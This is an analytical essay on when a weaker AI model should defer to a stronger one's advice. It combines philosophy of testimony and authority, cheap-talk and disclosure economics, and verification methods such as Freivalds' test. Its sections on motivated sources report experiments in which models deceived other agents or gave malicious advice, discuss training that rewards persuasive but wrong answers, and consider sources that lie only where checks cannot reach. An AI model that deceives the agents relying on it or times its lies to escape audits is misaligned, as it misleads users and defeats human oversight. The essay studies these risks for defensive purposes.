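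An anti-reductionist can be read as holding that a recipient may start with a high r without evidence for it. Roger White's argument about perception in *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006) challenges this view. Before asking, the small model gave a probability of 0.03 that the larger model would say B and be wrong. After hearing "B", it raises that probability to 0.25. The probability has to rise because a mistaken "B" is one way the larger model could have come to say "B". So the small model can never end up more confident in B than it was beforehand that this mistake wouldn't happen. White concludes that an appearance justifies a belief only if one has independent justification for rejecting the ways it could mislead. Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* argues in reply that default justification is compatible with Bayesian updating.

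For testimony, White's inequality seems to me correct but less damaging than it looks. It proves that the recipient must have thought a mistake unlikely before the report, but not that the recipient needed evidence to think so. An anti-reductionist can say that the default entitlement is an entitlement to assume this without evidence.

Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, by contrast, treats the general credibility of testimony as a hypothesis to test, which needs a starting probability above zero but no presumption in its favour. The tests can be indirect. Someone who hears that it is snowing in Maine can look for snow on the roof of a train from there, and finding it makes the report's source more credible. Similarly, the small model can't open the library to check a source's claim that all threads share one cache, but it can see whether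 memory use stays nearly flat as it adds threads.

Shogenji also argues that anyone who understands a language already has evidence for trusting its speakers, because people learn what words mean by comparing them with what they see. The argument applies less well to a language model, which learned most of its words from other words.

The dispute matters less once recipients have seen many of the source's answers marked right or wrong. Suppose a reductionist recipient starts as though it had seen a source give one right answer and three wrong ones, which is chance level for four options, and an anti-reductionist recipient starts as though it had seen nine right and one wrong. Both give B a probability of 0.10 before the source answers "B". The first then stays at 0.10, and the second rises to 0.75. If both first see the source get 18 out of 20 marked questions right, they will put B at 0.56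 and 0.75. After 90 out of 100, they will put it at 0.70 and 0.75. Without marked answers, they have no such evidence to bring their estimates together.

A developer who has to choose the starting value can do better than either recipient by using the measured average for systems of the same kind, as the company with the pool of advisers did. This is Hume's answer, except that it relies on the developer's experience instead of the hearer's. It works only to the extent that the unknown system resembles the ones the developer measured.

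## Should the weaker system set its own judgement aside?

Bayes' rule combines the larger model's answer with the small model's own estimate. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks that someone who has recognised an authority shouldn't combine the authority's view with their own. A review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her preemption thesis, according to which an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons instead of adding to them. This reason doesn't depend on what the authority believes, so if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite.

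Zagzebski adapted this view from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains it with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it, without weighing being late against the price of a ticket. The driver still has those other reasons but doesn't use them. On this view, if the small model suspects function A but the larger model blames function B, the small model should accept that B is at fault and give its own suspicion no weight, however strong it was.

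### How much does selective resistance cost?

Raz's main argument for setting one's own judgement aside is about accuracy. Suppose I know that an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do on some kind of question, but I still make up my own mind each time, giving the authority's answer some extra weight. I am then wrong only as often as the authority is when the extra weight changes my answer, but I go on making mistakes at my own higher rate when it doesn't. Raz concludes that I can reach the authority's level only by deferring every time.

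Suppose the two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 55, only the larger model is right on 30, only the smaller one is right on 5, and both are wrong on 10.

| What the small model does | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always uses its own answer | 60 |
| Resists in half of the disagreements, at random | 72.5 |
| Always defers | 85 |
| Resists only when the larger model is wrong | 90 |

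Random resistance lowers accuracy by 12.5 points because the larger model is right in 30 of the 35 disagreements. Zagzebski cites experiments in which people make a similar mistake. If a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise, people tend to predict green about 75 per cent of the time, so they are right on about 62.5 per cent of flashes. Rats are right on 75 per cent because they always choose green.

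But Raz assumes that the weaker party has no other relevant information, so it can't tell which disagreements it is likely to be right about. Suppose the small model keeps its own answer in a share h of the 5 disagreements where it is right and a share f of the 30 where it is wrong. Its score is then 85 + 5h − 30f, so resisting raises the score only if h is more than six times f. A small model that resists in 80% of the cases where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong scores 83, less than the 85 it would get by always deferring. If those shares are 60% and 5%, it scores 86.5.

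Lackey argues that several policies would beat constant deference, such as following the authority except when one knows it is wrong, is certain it is wrong, or finds what it says highly doubtful. The first policy can't do worse than deference, because nobody can know something false. Whether the other two do better depends on the six-to-one ratio, and a weak system may be certain for bad reasons. Still, Lackey is right that Raz's argument doesn't rule out a recipient whose doubts are good enough. An engineer can test whether a particular model is such a recipient by planting faults and measuring h and f.

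Lackey also points out that always following an authority doesn't require setting one's own reasons aside, since one could keep them and let the authority's word outweigh them every time. The recipient would give the same answers either way, but its confidence might differ. With the numbers above, the difference is tiny, because the larger model is right in 55 of the 65 cases where the two agree (85 per cent) and in 30 of the 35 where they disagree (86 per cent). If the models were just as accurate but made their mistakes independently, the larger model would be right 89 per cent of the time when they agreed and 79 per cent when they disagreed. A small model that had set its own opinion aside would be 85 per cent confident in both cases. One that had kept its opinion should still give the larger model's answer every time, but after a disagreement it would have more reason to back up the customer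 records first.

Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) raises another problem that agreement causes for preemption. Suppose the small model has already worked out correctly why the function is safe, and the larger model then outputs "safe". Under the preemption thesis, the small model should replace its explanation with the bare fact that the larger model agrees. That seems worse than keeping the explanation, especially if the small model will later have to change the function.

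### Answers that look absurd

Lackey's best-known objection concerns outrageous claims. Suppose a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. She has plenty of evidence against this, but if his word replaces all of it, she has no grounds left for rejecting the claim.

Zagzebski replies with the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient can trust her belief that the dose is too high more than her judgement that the doctor is an authority, so she can stop treating him as one. Lackey answers that the patient is then weighing the doctor's word against other evidence, which preemption was supposed to forbid. She adds that members of insular groups often don't find their leaders' claims outrageous, because the group taught them what to find outrageous. A small model trained on the larger model's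 outputs may be in a similar position.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemption but agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails. He compares a preempted reason to a widget's looking red after one has learned that a red light is shining on it. However vivid the colour looks, it is no longer evidence that the widget is red, and it isn't evidence that the light is not red.

Grundmann instead developed a narrower version of the thesis with Jan Constantin, in which an expert's judgement preempts only a layperson's reasons within the expert's domain. What belongs to a domain depends on the method used as well as the subject. An astronomer is much better than a layperson at predicting when a comet will return, but no better at seeing that it is in the sky. So if the larger model calls a function safe but the small model has just seen the count come out wrong, the small model can keep relying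 on what it saw. It can also use what it knows about how many other experts agree.

If the function merely looks dangerous to the small model, though, Grundmann would have it accept the larger model's answer. In his example, a beginner in logic finds an argument clearly invalid, but a hurried instructor says it is valid. The student should believe the instructor even without an explanation. Some truths look absurd to people who haven't worked them out. For example, if a rope fitted tightly around the equator were 12 metres longer, it could hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round. A weaker model that rejected every claim that looked absurd to it would lose much of the benefit of a stronger adviser.

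Grundmann also denies that the absurdity of an expert's claim can be evidence that the expert has made a mistake. This may be reasonable for people, who rarely have statistics on their own reactions. But an engineer can collect the larger model's answers that the small model gave less than a 1 per cent chance of being right, and count how many were wrong. If most were, the small model has good reason to resist such answers. This needn't conflict with preemption, because the evidence is how often the small model's reaction has been right, not the preempted reasons behind it.

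### Advisers and unshared evidence

Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers, whose testimony is always weighed alongside other evidence. Her model is the expert witness in court. Both sides may call experts, and the jurors reach a verdict on all the evidence. This would make little sense if each expert's word replaced the jurors' other reasons. An adviser should also be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, and whose only basis is a competent colleague's word. The oncologist may know that the diagnosis is right, but she can't explain or defend it, and Lackey thinks she is in no position to assert it as an expert.

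Lackey believes this also makes experts easier to identify, since a novice who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable may still be able to tell which one explains things better. This helps much less with language models, because they can explain a wrong answer very clearly. More usefully, she points out that someone who has relied on an authority for years may have gathered no evidence of their own, and so have nothing to fall back on if they stop trusting it. The small model would have the same problem if the larger model were withdrawn. Having it record its own answer before it asks the larger model would preserve some independent judgement and supply the data for estimating h and f.

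Grundmann's argument for preemption also shows where preemption should stop. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had that kind of experience too and took it into account. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, she counts it twice and moves away from the judgement of someone who reasons about physics better than she does. Her new view will therefore probably be less rational than his.

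This works only if Sara has no reason to think she has evidence Einstein lacked. Grundmann also requires that she have no reason to think Einstein was relying on considerations from outside physics, or that the evidence permits several equally rational answers. Grundmann thinks exceptions are unusual between laypeople and experts. They may be common between models, because a small model working inside a project often has files that no one sent to the stronger model.

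In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks what people should do when an AI system is more reliable than they are. He argues that the usual objections to preemption apply even more strongly to such systems. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered whatever they know. They may depend on AI for so much of their information that they can't see when it has misled them. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis has no reasoning to replace it. Lange also says that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user. This is less true of a language model, whose answers may vary from one try to the next.

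Lange's alternative is to treat the system's output as one contributory reason among others. In practice, this means deferring unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

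Lange's view, which Lange presents as a rival to preemption, is close to Grundmann's version of preemption, which also makes an exception for unshared evidence. The two views differ mainly when no exception applies. Grundmann would then have the recipient give its own reasons no weight, while Lange would let those reasons raise or lower the recipient's confidence. Lange's view gives the better result when the recipient and the stronger system make mistakes independently, because their agreement should then raise confidence. Lange sees practical advantages too. People who keep weighing their own reasons are less likely to lose their skills, and human oversight is useful apart from any moral argument for it, because someone has to notice when an exception applies. But Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for this kind of deference, which includes sustained accuracy and continuing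 checks on reliability.

The exception for unshared evidence could easily satisfy the six-to-one ratio. Suppose the small model resists only when it has a relevant file that the larger model hasn't seen, and that it has such a file in four of the five disagreements where it is right and two of the thirty where it is wrong. It then scores 87. A patient can only guess what her doctor took into account, but a log can record which files each model received, so a written rule for models that take advice could state this exception quite precisely.

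### Matching an expert's probabilities

All of this treats the expert's answer as a simple yes or no. If the expert gives a probability, the usual way to state full deference is

P(H | the expert's credence in H is x) = x

where a credence is a degree of belief. If the larger model is 95 per cent confident that the function is safe, the small model should be 95 per cent confident too.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, points out that deferring to an expert means deferring both to her information and to her judgement in using it. A weather forecaster may know far more than I do about tomorrow's weather but be too drunk to draw sensible conclusions. Or she may reason well but lack something I know. In Elga's example, the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent, but I have been secretly seeding the clouds. I should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding,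 rather than adopt her 5 per cent or ignore her.

Elga calls someone an expert if I should match their credences as they stand, and a guru if I should match the credences they would have given my extra information. If P′ is the adviser's set of credences and X is what I know that the adviser doesn't, the two rules are:

Expert: P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

Guru: P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

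Elga thinks complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, I should conclude that something had gone wrong with her. Even a perfect adviser wouldn't deserve absolute trust, since I can't be certain I have found one. In ordinary cases, Elga says, how much I defer should depend on how likely I thought it was, before working through the question, that the adviser would be right if we disagreed. For the two models above, that probability is 30 in 35. The small model shouldn't lower it just because its own reasoning seems convincing in a particular case. Otherwise it could come to think itself the better judge by disagreeing often and assuming it was usually right.

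### Letting the expert decide

A system cannot match an expert's credences if the expert doubts that it is the expert. For example, the larger model might be the best judge available but only 70 per cent sure of this. On the supposition that the larger model is the best judge, the small model must be 100 per cent sure of that, but matching the larger model's credences would make it only 70 per cent sure. Ned Hall and others fixed the rule by having the recipient adopt the credences the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert.

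Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, show that the repaired rule is too weak. They describe a source that always gives the true one of two possibilities a probability of only 20 per cent. It satisfies the rule because, if it learned what its own probabilities were, it could work out which possibility was true. But anyone who let it place their bets would lose every time.

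Dorst and colleagues therefore propose a principle they call total trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

my estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, ≥ t

So if I learn that the expert's estimate is high, mine should be high too, but the two don't have to match. They prove that I totally trust an expert in this sense exactly when I would rather base every decision on the expert's probabilities than on my own current ones. Those decisions still serve my goals, so the result doesn't cover an expert with different goals. They also prove that total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as mine on every reasonable measure of accuracy, meaning every measure on which honest estimates have the best expected score.

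The theorem about decisions applies to an expert on everything. For an expert on one particular question, Dorst and colleagues proved that preferring to let the expert decide implies total trust, but the converse is only a conjecture. The accuracy result holds for single quantities, which helps because the larger model is unlikely to be the better judge of everything.

The LessWrong post *local trust*, which draws on the paper, gives an example of someone who would let an expert decide but wouldn't adopt her credences. In the example, you think there is a 40 per cent chance of rain, and Alice, a forecaster, will say 100, 75, 25 or 0 per cent. If you learn only that she said at least 75, your probability becomes 75 per cent. If you learn that she said exactly 75, it becomes 70, because she is slightly overconfident.

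Suppose that over 200 days Alice forecasts a 100 per cent chance of rain on 10 days, and it rains on all of them. She forecasts 75 per cent on another 50 days, and it rains on 35. Each day you can pay £72 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains. If you decide without hearing from Alice, you put the chance of rain at 40 per cent every day, so you never buy and you make nothing. If you let her decide, she buys on 60 days and you make £180. If you hear her forecast and then decide for yourself, you buy only on the 10 days when she is certain, and you make £280.

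You can therefore trust an adviser enough to let her decide for you and still improve on her advice after hearing it. Improving on the advice seems to me a better aim for a weaker model than preemption, if the model has good evidence about how the adviser errs. Someone who didn't know that Alice's 75 per cent should be read as 70 would have no basis for correcting it, and a weak model that guessed at such corrections might do worse than one that let the adviser decide.

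### A file that only the weaker model has read

Suppose the larger model has seen the function and puts the chance that it is safe to run in parallel at 95 per cent. The small model has also read a settings file, which shows that all threads share one cache. If it treats the larger model as an expert in Elga's sense, it will adopt the 95 per cent figure and ignore the settings file. If it relies only on its own judgement, it has to work out how dangerous a shared cache is, which the larger model is better able to do.

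Treating the larger model as a guru combines its judgement with what the small model has learned from the file. Suppose the larger model estimates that 4 per cent of projects share a cache like this, and that the function is safe in 20 per cent of those and 98 per cent of the others. Its overall probability that the function is safe is then 0.04 × 0.20 + 0.96 × 0.98, or about 95 per cent. But the small model should adopt the larger model's probability given a shared cache, which is 20 per cent. Before reading the file, the small model might reasonably have let the larger one decide whether to run the function, but now it should do so only after passing on what the file contains.

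The small model doesn't have access to these conditional probabilities, but it can send the larger model the file and query it again. It should send the text rather than a summary, because the larger model couldn't check a summary against the file. If it isn't allowed to share the file, it can request the probability that the function would fail if all threads shared one cache. If it can't send any more queries, it has to make its own estimate of the setting's effect, and it should probably hold off running the function in parallel, since waiting does less harm than corrupting two million records.

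If the larger model reads the file and still gives 95 per cent, the small model no longer has evidence that the larger one lacks, so neither Grundmann's exception nor Lange's fourth condition applies. Before accepting the answer, the small model should ask what the setting does and how it affects the function, because a setting is easy to overlook in a long file. If the reply describes the setting correctly and explains, say, that the function never writes to the cache, the small model's only remaining objection is its general belief that shared caches are dangerous. The larger model has already taken that danger into account, so the small model should accept its answer.

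## What if the stronger system has reason to mislead?

The small model accepted the larger one's answer about the shared cache because the larger model knows more about caches. Knowing more makes the larger model more likely to work out the right answer, but not more likely to report what it worked out. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction from psychology, which separates vigilance about a source's competence from vigilance about its motives.

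Suppose half of all functions are safe, and there is a one in ten chance that the larger model reports "safe" whatever it finds, perhaps because its training rewarded that answer. The table shows how much the small model should then trust a report of "safe".

| How often the source judges correctly | Chance that "safe" is true if the source is certainly sincere | Chance that "safe" is true if there is a 1 in 10 chance it always says "safe" | Share of false "safe" reports that are insincere |
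|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 36% |
| 95% | 95% | 87% | 69% |
| 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

When the stronger system says "safe", greater competence still helps, but it can't raise the small model's confidence above 91 per cent, because even a system that judges functions perfectly might always say "safe". As competence rises, honest mistakes become rarer and insincerity accounts for more of the false reports. A report of "unsafe" keeps its full value as evidence, since only a sincere source would give it.

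A wide gap in ability also makes lies harder to catch. Suppose the small model can find the fault in 60 of 100 unsafe functions by itself. If a source calls some of the 100 "safe" at random, the small model will catch about 60 per cent of these lies. But a source that can predict which faults the small model will miss could lie about only the other 40 and go undetected. If the gap widens and the small model can find only 20 of the faults, the source could lie about the other 80 undetected.

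There is little sign that more capable models are more sincere. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents chose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room" that cost a point. Food was worth more to an agent that didn't share it, and only one agent knew which room to avoid. Its instructions asked it to maximise its score and described its knowledge as secret, but didn't tell it to deceive the others. Across eight frontier models, the informed agent acted deceptively in 73 per cent of runs, with rates from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for three models. Deception here included staying silent, but Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90 per cent of its runs. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were not less deceptive.

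### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to send and the recipient can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such a message can convey when the sender and recipient want somewhat different things.

Suppose a job needs between 0 and 100 rented machines, with every number equally likely, and only the larger model knows how many. The smaller model does best if it rents exactly what the job needs. The larger model's training has rewarded it for getting users to rent 12 more than they need. Each model's loss is the square of the difference between the number rented and the number it prefers.

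Exact numbers can't stay believable here. If the small model believed them, the larger model would do best to add 12. If the small model learned to subtract 12, the larger one would do best to add 24, and so on. But a vaguer message can stay believable. Suppose the larger model says only "few", meaning up to 26 machines, or "many", meaning more than 26, and the small model rents the midpoint of that range, 13 or 63. If the job needs 20 machines, the larger model wants it to rent 32. Since 13 is closer to 32 than 63 is, the larger model does best to say "few", which is true.

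Sobel and Crawford proved that in every stable arrangement, the source reveals only the range that contains the answer. The closer the two sides' interests, the more ranges there can be. In this example, a bias of 1 machine allows seven ranges, a bias of 4 allows four, and a bias of 25 or more allows only one, so the message carries no information. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) adds that a yes-or-no message can't carry any information if the source wants the same action whatever the truth, as with a source that always wants to hear that the code will run in parallel.

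The larger model also loses from its own bias. With two ranges, the number of machines rented typically misses the larger model's ideal by about 22. If the larger model could commit to telling the truth, it would always miss by 12 machines. A developer therefore has a selfish reason to make a biased adviser honest, provided the developer can convince recipients that it is honest.

Language models don't seem to play this game as the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the source's role and found that they mostly stated the true value plus their bias. In the example, they would say 52 when the job needed 40. Asking the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. A recipient that knows the bias, or can estimate it from past answers, can subtract it.

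The models may still have been able to act strategically. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allowed, the four reasoning models gave a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, and the other four almost never did. But being vague wouldn't have helped the models in this experiment, because the simulated recipient had already learned how each model's messages related to the truth. So we can't infer much from the results about a source whose bias is unknown or changes from one question to the next.

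### When silence is informative

The weaker system is better off if the stronger one can withhold facts but can't falsify them. Suppose the larger model has a signed test log for the library, which it can show or withhold but not alter. The log grades the library from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely.

If the small model treated silence as an average rating of 3, a source that wanted the library to look good would show every 4 and 5. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so the source would do better to show a 3 as well. That would leave only 1 and 2, so it would also show a 2, and silence would mean a 1. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves that a salesman does best to disclose everything when the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is withheld, and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

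Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If the small model has room to read only three of ten test results, it should expect the stronger system to show it the best three. It would learn more about a typical result by choosing the three tests itself.

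The argument works only if the recipient knows the source has the information. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) reviews two ways it can fail. Disclosure may be costly, or the recipient may be unable to tell whether a silent source is hiding something or doesn't know. Suppose half of all libraries fail a stress test, and the source reports passes but hides failures. If the recipient knows the source ran the test, silence means the library failed. If there is only an even chance that the source ran it, silence raises the probability of failure from 50 to 67 per cent. If the chance is one in ten, the probability rises to only 53 per cent. An engineer can make silence much more informative by giving the small model a list of the tests the larger one has run.

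*Four Bridges* offers some evidence that this matters in practice, although the agents' messages there were unverifiable. At first, the other agents didn't know that one agent knew which room was deadly. When Casey and colleagues told them there was such an agent, without identifying it, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol went from deceiving in 90 per cent of runs to none. But the number of runs with outright false statements rose from one to 42, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied knowing which room was deadly.

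*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes free lying and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a range. Most messages between models probably fall between them, because a recipient can check parts of each message. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) reports that partly verifiable explanations helped agents coordinate when paired with random audits, while explanations without audits remained unreliable.

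### What fifty clean checks show

Suppose the small model's developer starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the larger model is insincere, which is a probability of 10 per cent. An insincere source would lie on 5 per cent of its claims, and it can't tell which ones the developer will check. The developer checks 50 claims at random and finds no lies. A sincere source would certainly produce that result, and an insincere one would produce it with probability 0.95^50, or about 0.077. The new odds are

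1/9 × 0.95^50 ≈ 1/117

so the probability of insincerity is now below 1 per cent.

Sincere sources also make mistakes, so a false claim isn't proof of a lie. If every source makes honest mistakes on 2 per cent of claims, and an insincere one also lies on 5 per cent of the rest, 50 clean checks still give odds of 1 to 117 that the source is insincere. One false claim among the 50 raises the odds to about 1 to 32, and two return them to roughly the starting 1 to 9. The developer might learn more by examining the false claims than by counting them, since lies are more likely than honest mistakes to favour the source.

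Rare lies take many more checks to rule out. If an insincere source would lie in only 1 per cent of its claims, 50 clean checks lower the odds that a source is insincere only to about 1 to 15, and reaching 1 to 117 takes about 255 clean checks. A source that lies once in 10,000 claims can still do great damage if that lie is about the customer database.

If an insincere source would lie only where no check is possible, the developer learns nothing about its sincerity from the checks. Both kinds of source would pass all 50 with certainty, so the odds stay at 1 to 9, as they would after 5,000 checks. The checks still show that the source is competent on the claims the developer can check.

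A developer will rarely know which kind of insincerity to expect. Suppose it splits the initial 10 per cent probability of insincerity equally between the two kinds. After 50 clean checks, the odds of insincerity are about 1 to 17, and about 93 per cent of the remaining probability of insincerity is that the source lies only where nobody can check. Further checks cannot bring the odds below 1 to 18. As with any track record, the result applies to unchecked claims only if the source treats them like the checked ones.

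### Do models allow for motives?

Wu and colleagues tested whether language models discount what a motivated source tells them. In their first experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a noisy image. They then saw another player's answer, which that player had either offered as advice or written down privately. Both models shifted their estimates more towards private answers than towards advice, as people do. Seeing a private answer rather than advice resembles finding the larger model's log rather than being told that the function is safe. The models also shifted their estimates more when the two players were cooperating than when they were competing.

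In the second experiment, 16 speakers recommended products in finance, property and medicine. They ranged from a stranger to a lover, and gained different amounts if the listener followed the recommendation. The researchers compared the models with a Bayesian listener that assumes a speaker chooses words to increase

λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's gain)

where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for complete selfishness to 1 for complete altruism. They asked each model how benevolent the speaker was, how attractive the incentive was, and how good the product was likely to be, then checked whether the third answer followed from the first two. For four leading models of the time that didn't use extended reasoning, the correlation with the Bayesian listener was between 0.79 and 0.91. It was about 0.7 for the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and only 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

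In the third experiment, which used 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, every correlation was below 0.2. Reminding the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31. Shorter segments generally gave better results, which suggests that the sales talk distracted the models. These correlations measure only whether a model's behavior matched its own assessment of the speaker, so they could be high even if the model badly misjudged whom to trust. The models are old, but the gap between tidy scenarios and real ones appears in newer models too.

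Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six newer models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, and picking the one code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 advised them and had the correct solutions in advance, so it was by far the stronger system on every task. The researchers told it to help in some runs and to mislead in others.

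| | Solved, average of all three tasks | Solved, code changes only |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 71% | 67% |
| Helpful advice | 91% | 98% |
| Malicious advice | 31% | 41% |

The models could usually recognise bad advice when asked about it. They rated the malicious adviser's suggestions at −0.47 on average and the helpful adviser's at 0.54, on a scale from −1 (an action that defeats the task) to 1 (an ideal action). Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could judge the advice but followed it out of misplaced trust. There were only 24 tasks, so the results for individual models are rough, but the overall drop is large.

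The researchers then built a program around the model that asked it to choose an action without seeing the advice, and separately to rate the advised action without seeing the adviser's arguments. The program followed the adviser only if its trust in the adviser, updated from that rating, exceeded the model's own success rate. This raised the solve rate under malicious advice from 31 to 67 per cent, but lowered it under helpful advice from 91 to 74 per cent. A simple warning that the advice might be manipulative gave solve rates of about 49 per cent under malicious advice and 76 per cent under helpful advice.

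The program's protection is less impressive compared with ignoring the adviser, since the models solve 71 per cent of the tasks that way. If fewer than about 32 per cent of advisers are malicious, the models solve more tasks by taking advice without the program. If more than about 39 per cent are malicious, the models solve more by taking no advice. Between those figures, the program is better than either alternative, but by less than one percentage point. Its benefit is small mainly because it required a high rating before a model followed advice. On a task with a single decision, a model with a success rate of 67 per cent would follow the adviser only after rating the advised action above about 0.82. Solve rates count every failure equally, so a developer who fears a virus more than a missed bargain might reasonably prefer the program even when fewer than 32 per cent of advisers are malicious.

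Suspicion can do harm when the source is honest. In *Four Bridges*, 44 per cent of agents that voiced doubt about an honest warning entered the death room, compared with 21 per cent of those that voiced none. The doubt may not have caused all of that difference, since the experiment didn't assign agents to be sceptical. But a recipient that distrusts every source would also ignore warnings it needs.

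### Misleading without lying

A source can also mislead without saying anything it believes is false. Graders who can't tell which answers are right will tend to prefer a confident explanation to "probably safe, but I couldn't confirm how the cache works". Training on their scores makes the model more persuasive whether or not it is right. The model might then run the function in parallel in its own work, and so pass the behavioural test for sincerity, even though it is wrong about the function.

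The evidence that training has this effect is less direct than the evidence about recipients. Wu and colleagues mention earlier work in which training on human preferences increased fabrication and deception. Casey and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, may encourage deception when deception is rewarded, but they didn't test this.

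Training a system to persuade would also make its arguments weaker evidence. Suppose a source can give a convincing argument for 80 per cent of its true claims and 20 per cent of its false ones. A convincing argument then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4. If training raises those figures to 95 and 80 per cent, the multiplier falls to about 1.2. A small model that kept multiplying by 4 would become overconfident, even though the source had become better at arguing for its true claims.

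A developer could test for this using questions that graders couldn't settle when the stronger system answered them, but that later events settled. If the stronger system's most convincing explanations were no more accurate than its hesitant ones, the weaker system should stop treating a convincing explanation as a reason to believe the stronger one on such questions.

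## When can checking or argument take the place of trust?

How convincing the larger model sounds matters less if the small model can check its claim, and some claims can be backed by evidence that is much easier to check than to find. If the larger model calls the function unsafe, it can give an order of steps in which two threads overwrite each other's count. Finding such an order may take a long search, but replaying it takes a moment. When the count comes out one short, the small model has confirmed the problem without needing to know whether the larger one is competent or sincere.

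A verdict of "safe" is a claim about every order in which the threads' steps could run, so no single run can confirm it. Two threads of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways. To check a claim like that, the small model needs a method that covers every case without trying each one. Such methods exist for some kinds of claim, and the best of them work even when the source is trying to deceive.

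### Freivalds' test

The small model needs the product of two matrices, A and B, each a table of whole numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, so the small model sends the problem to the larger one, which returns a table C as its answer for AB.

Freivalds' test, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, checks C without working out the product. The small model generates a column, r, of 1,000 random numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It multiplies B by r, then A by the result, to get A(Br). It also multiplies C by r to get Cr. If C is the true product, A(Br) equals Cr, so a mismatch proves that C is wrong. Each of these three steps takes at most a million multiplications, so the whole test takes at most three million.

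A wrong C can still pass by luck, but the chance is at most one half. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero, say d in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr is

(a sum that doesn't involve r_j) + d × r_j

Changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes this entry by d, whatever the other coin tosses were. The entry therefore can't be zero for both values of r_j, so at least one of these two equally likely values exposes the error.

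For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the larger model returns 51 instead of 50, the check misses the error when r is (0, 0) or (1, 0), because both multiply the column containing the error by zero. It catches the error when r is (0, 1) or (1, 1).

If the small model repeats the test 20 times with fresh coin tosses, a wrong product passes every time with probability at most

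(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

which is under one in a million. The 20 runs take about 60 million multiplications, 6 per cent of what the product itself would take. This is the chance that a wrong product passes, which isn't quite the chance that a product is wrong given that it passed. If one in ten of the source's products is wrong, a product that passes has at most about a one in nine million chance of being wrong.

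The larger model must not be able to predict the random vector r before it commits to its claimed product C, because it could then choose errors that cancel out. Apart from that, the guarantee doesn't depend on the source. A developer learns little from fifty clean spot checks of a source that lies once in 10,000 claims, but Freivalds' test would almost certainly catch the lie if it were about a matrix product.

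### Proof by questioning

Computer scientists study such checks more generally as interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim by answering its questions. A good procedure is complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover, however clever, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

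In a common illustration, a prover tells a verifier who can't see colours that two socks differ in colour. The verifier holds up one sock in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the socks. The verifier then shows the socks again and asks whether they were swapped. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but has to guess if the socks are identical, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the verifier has good reason to be sure that the colours differ, despite being unable to see the difference.

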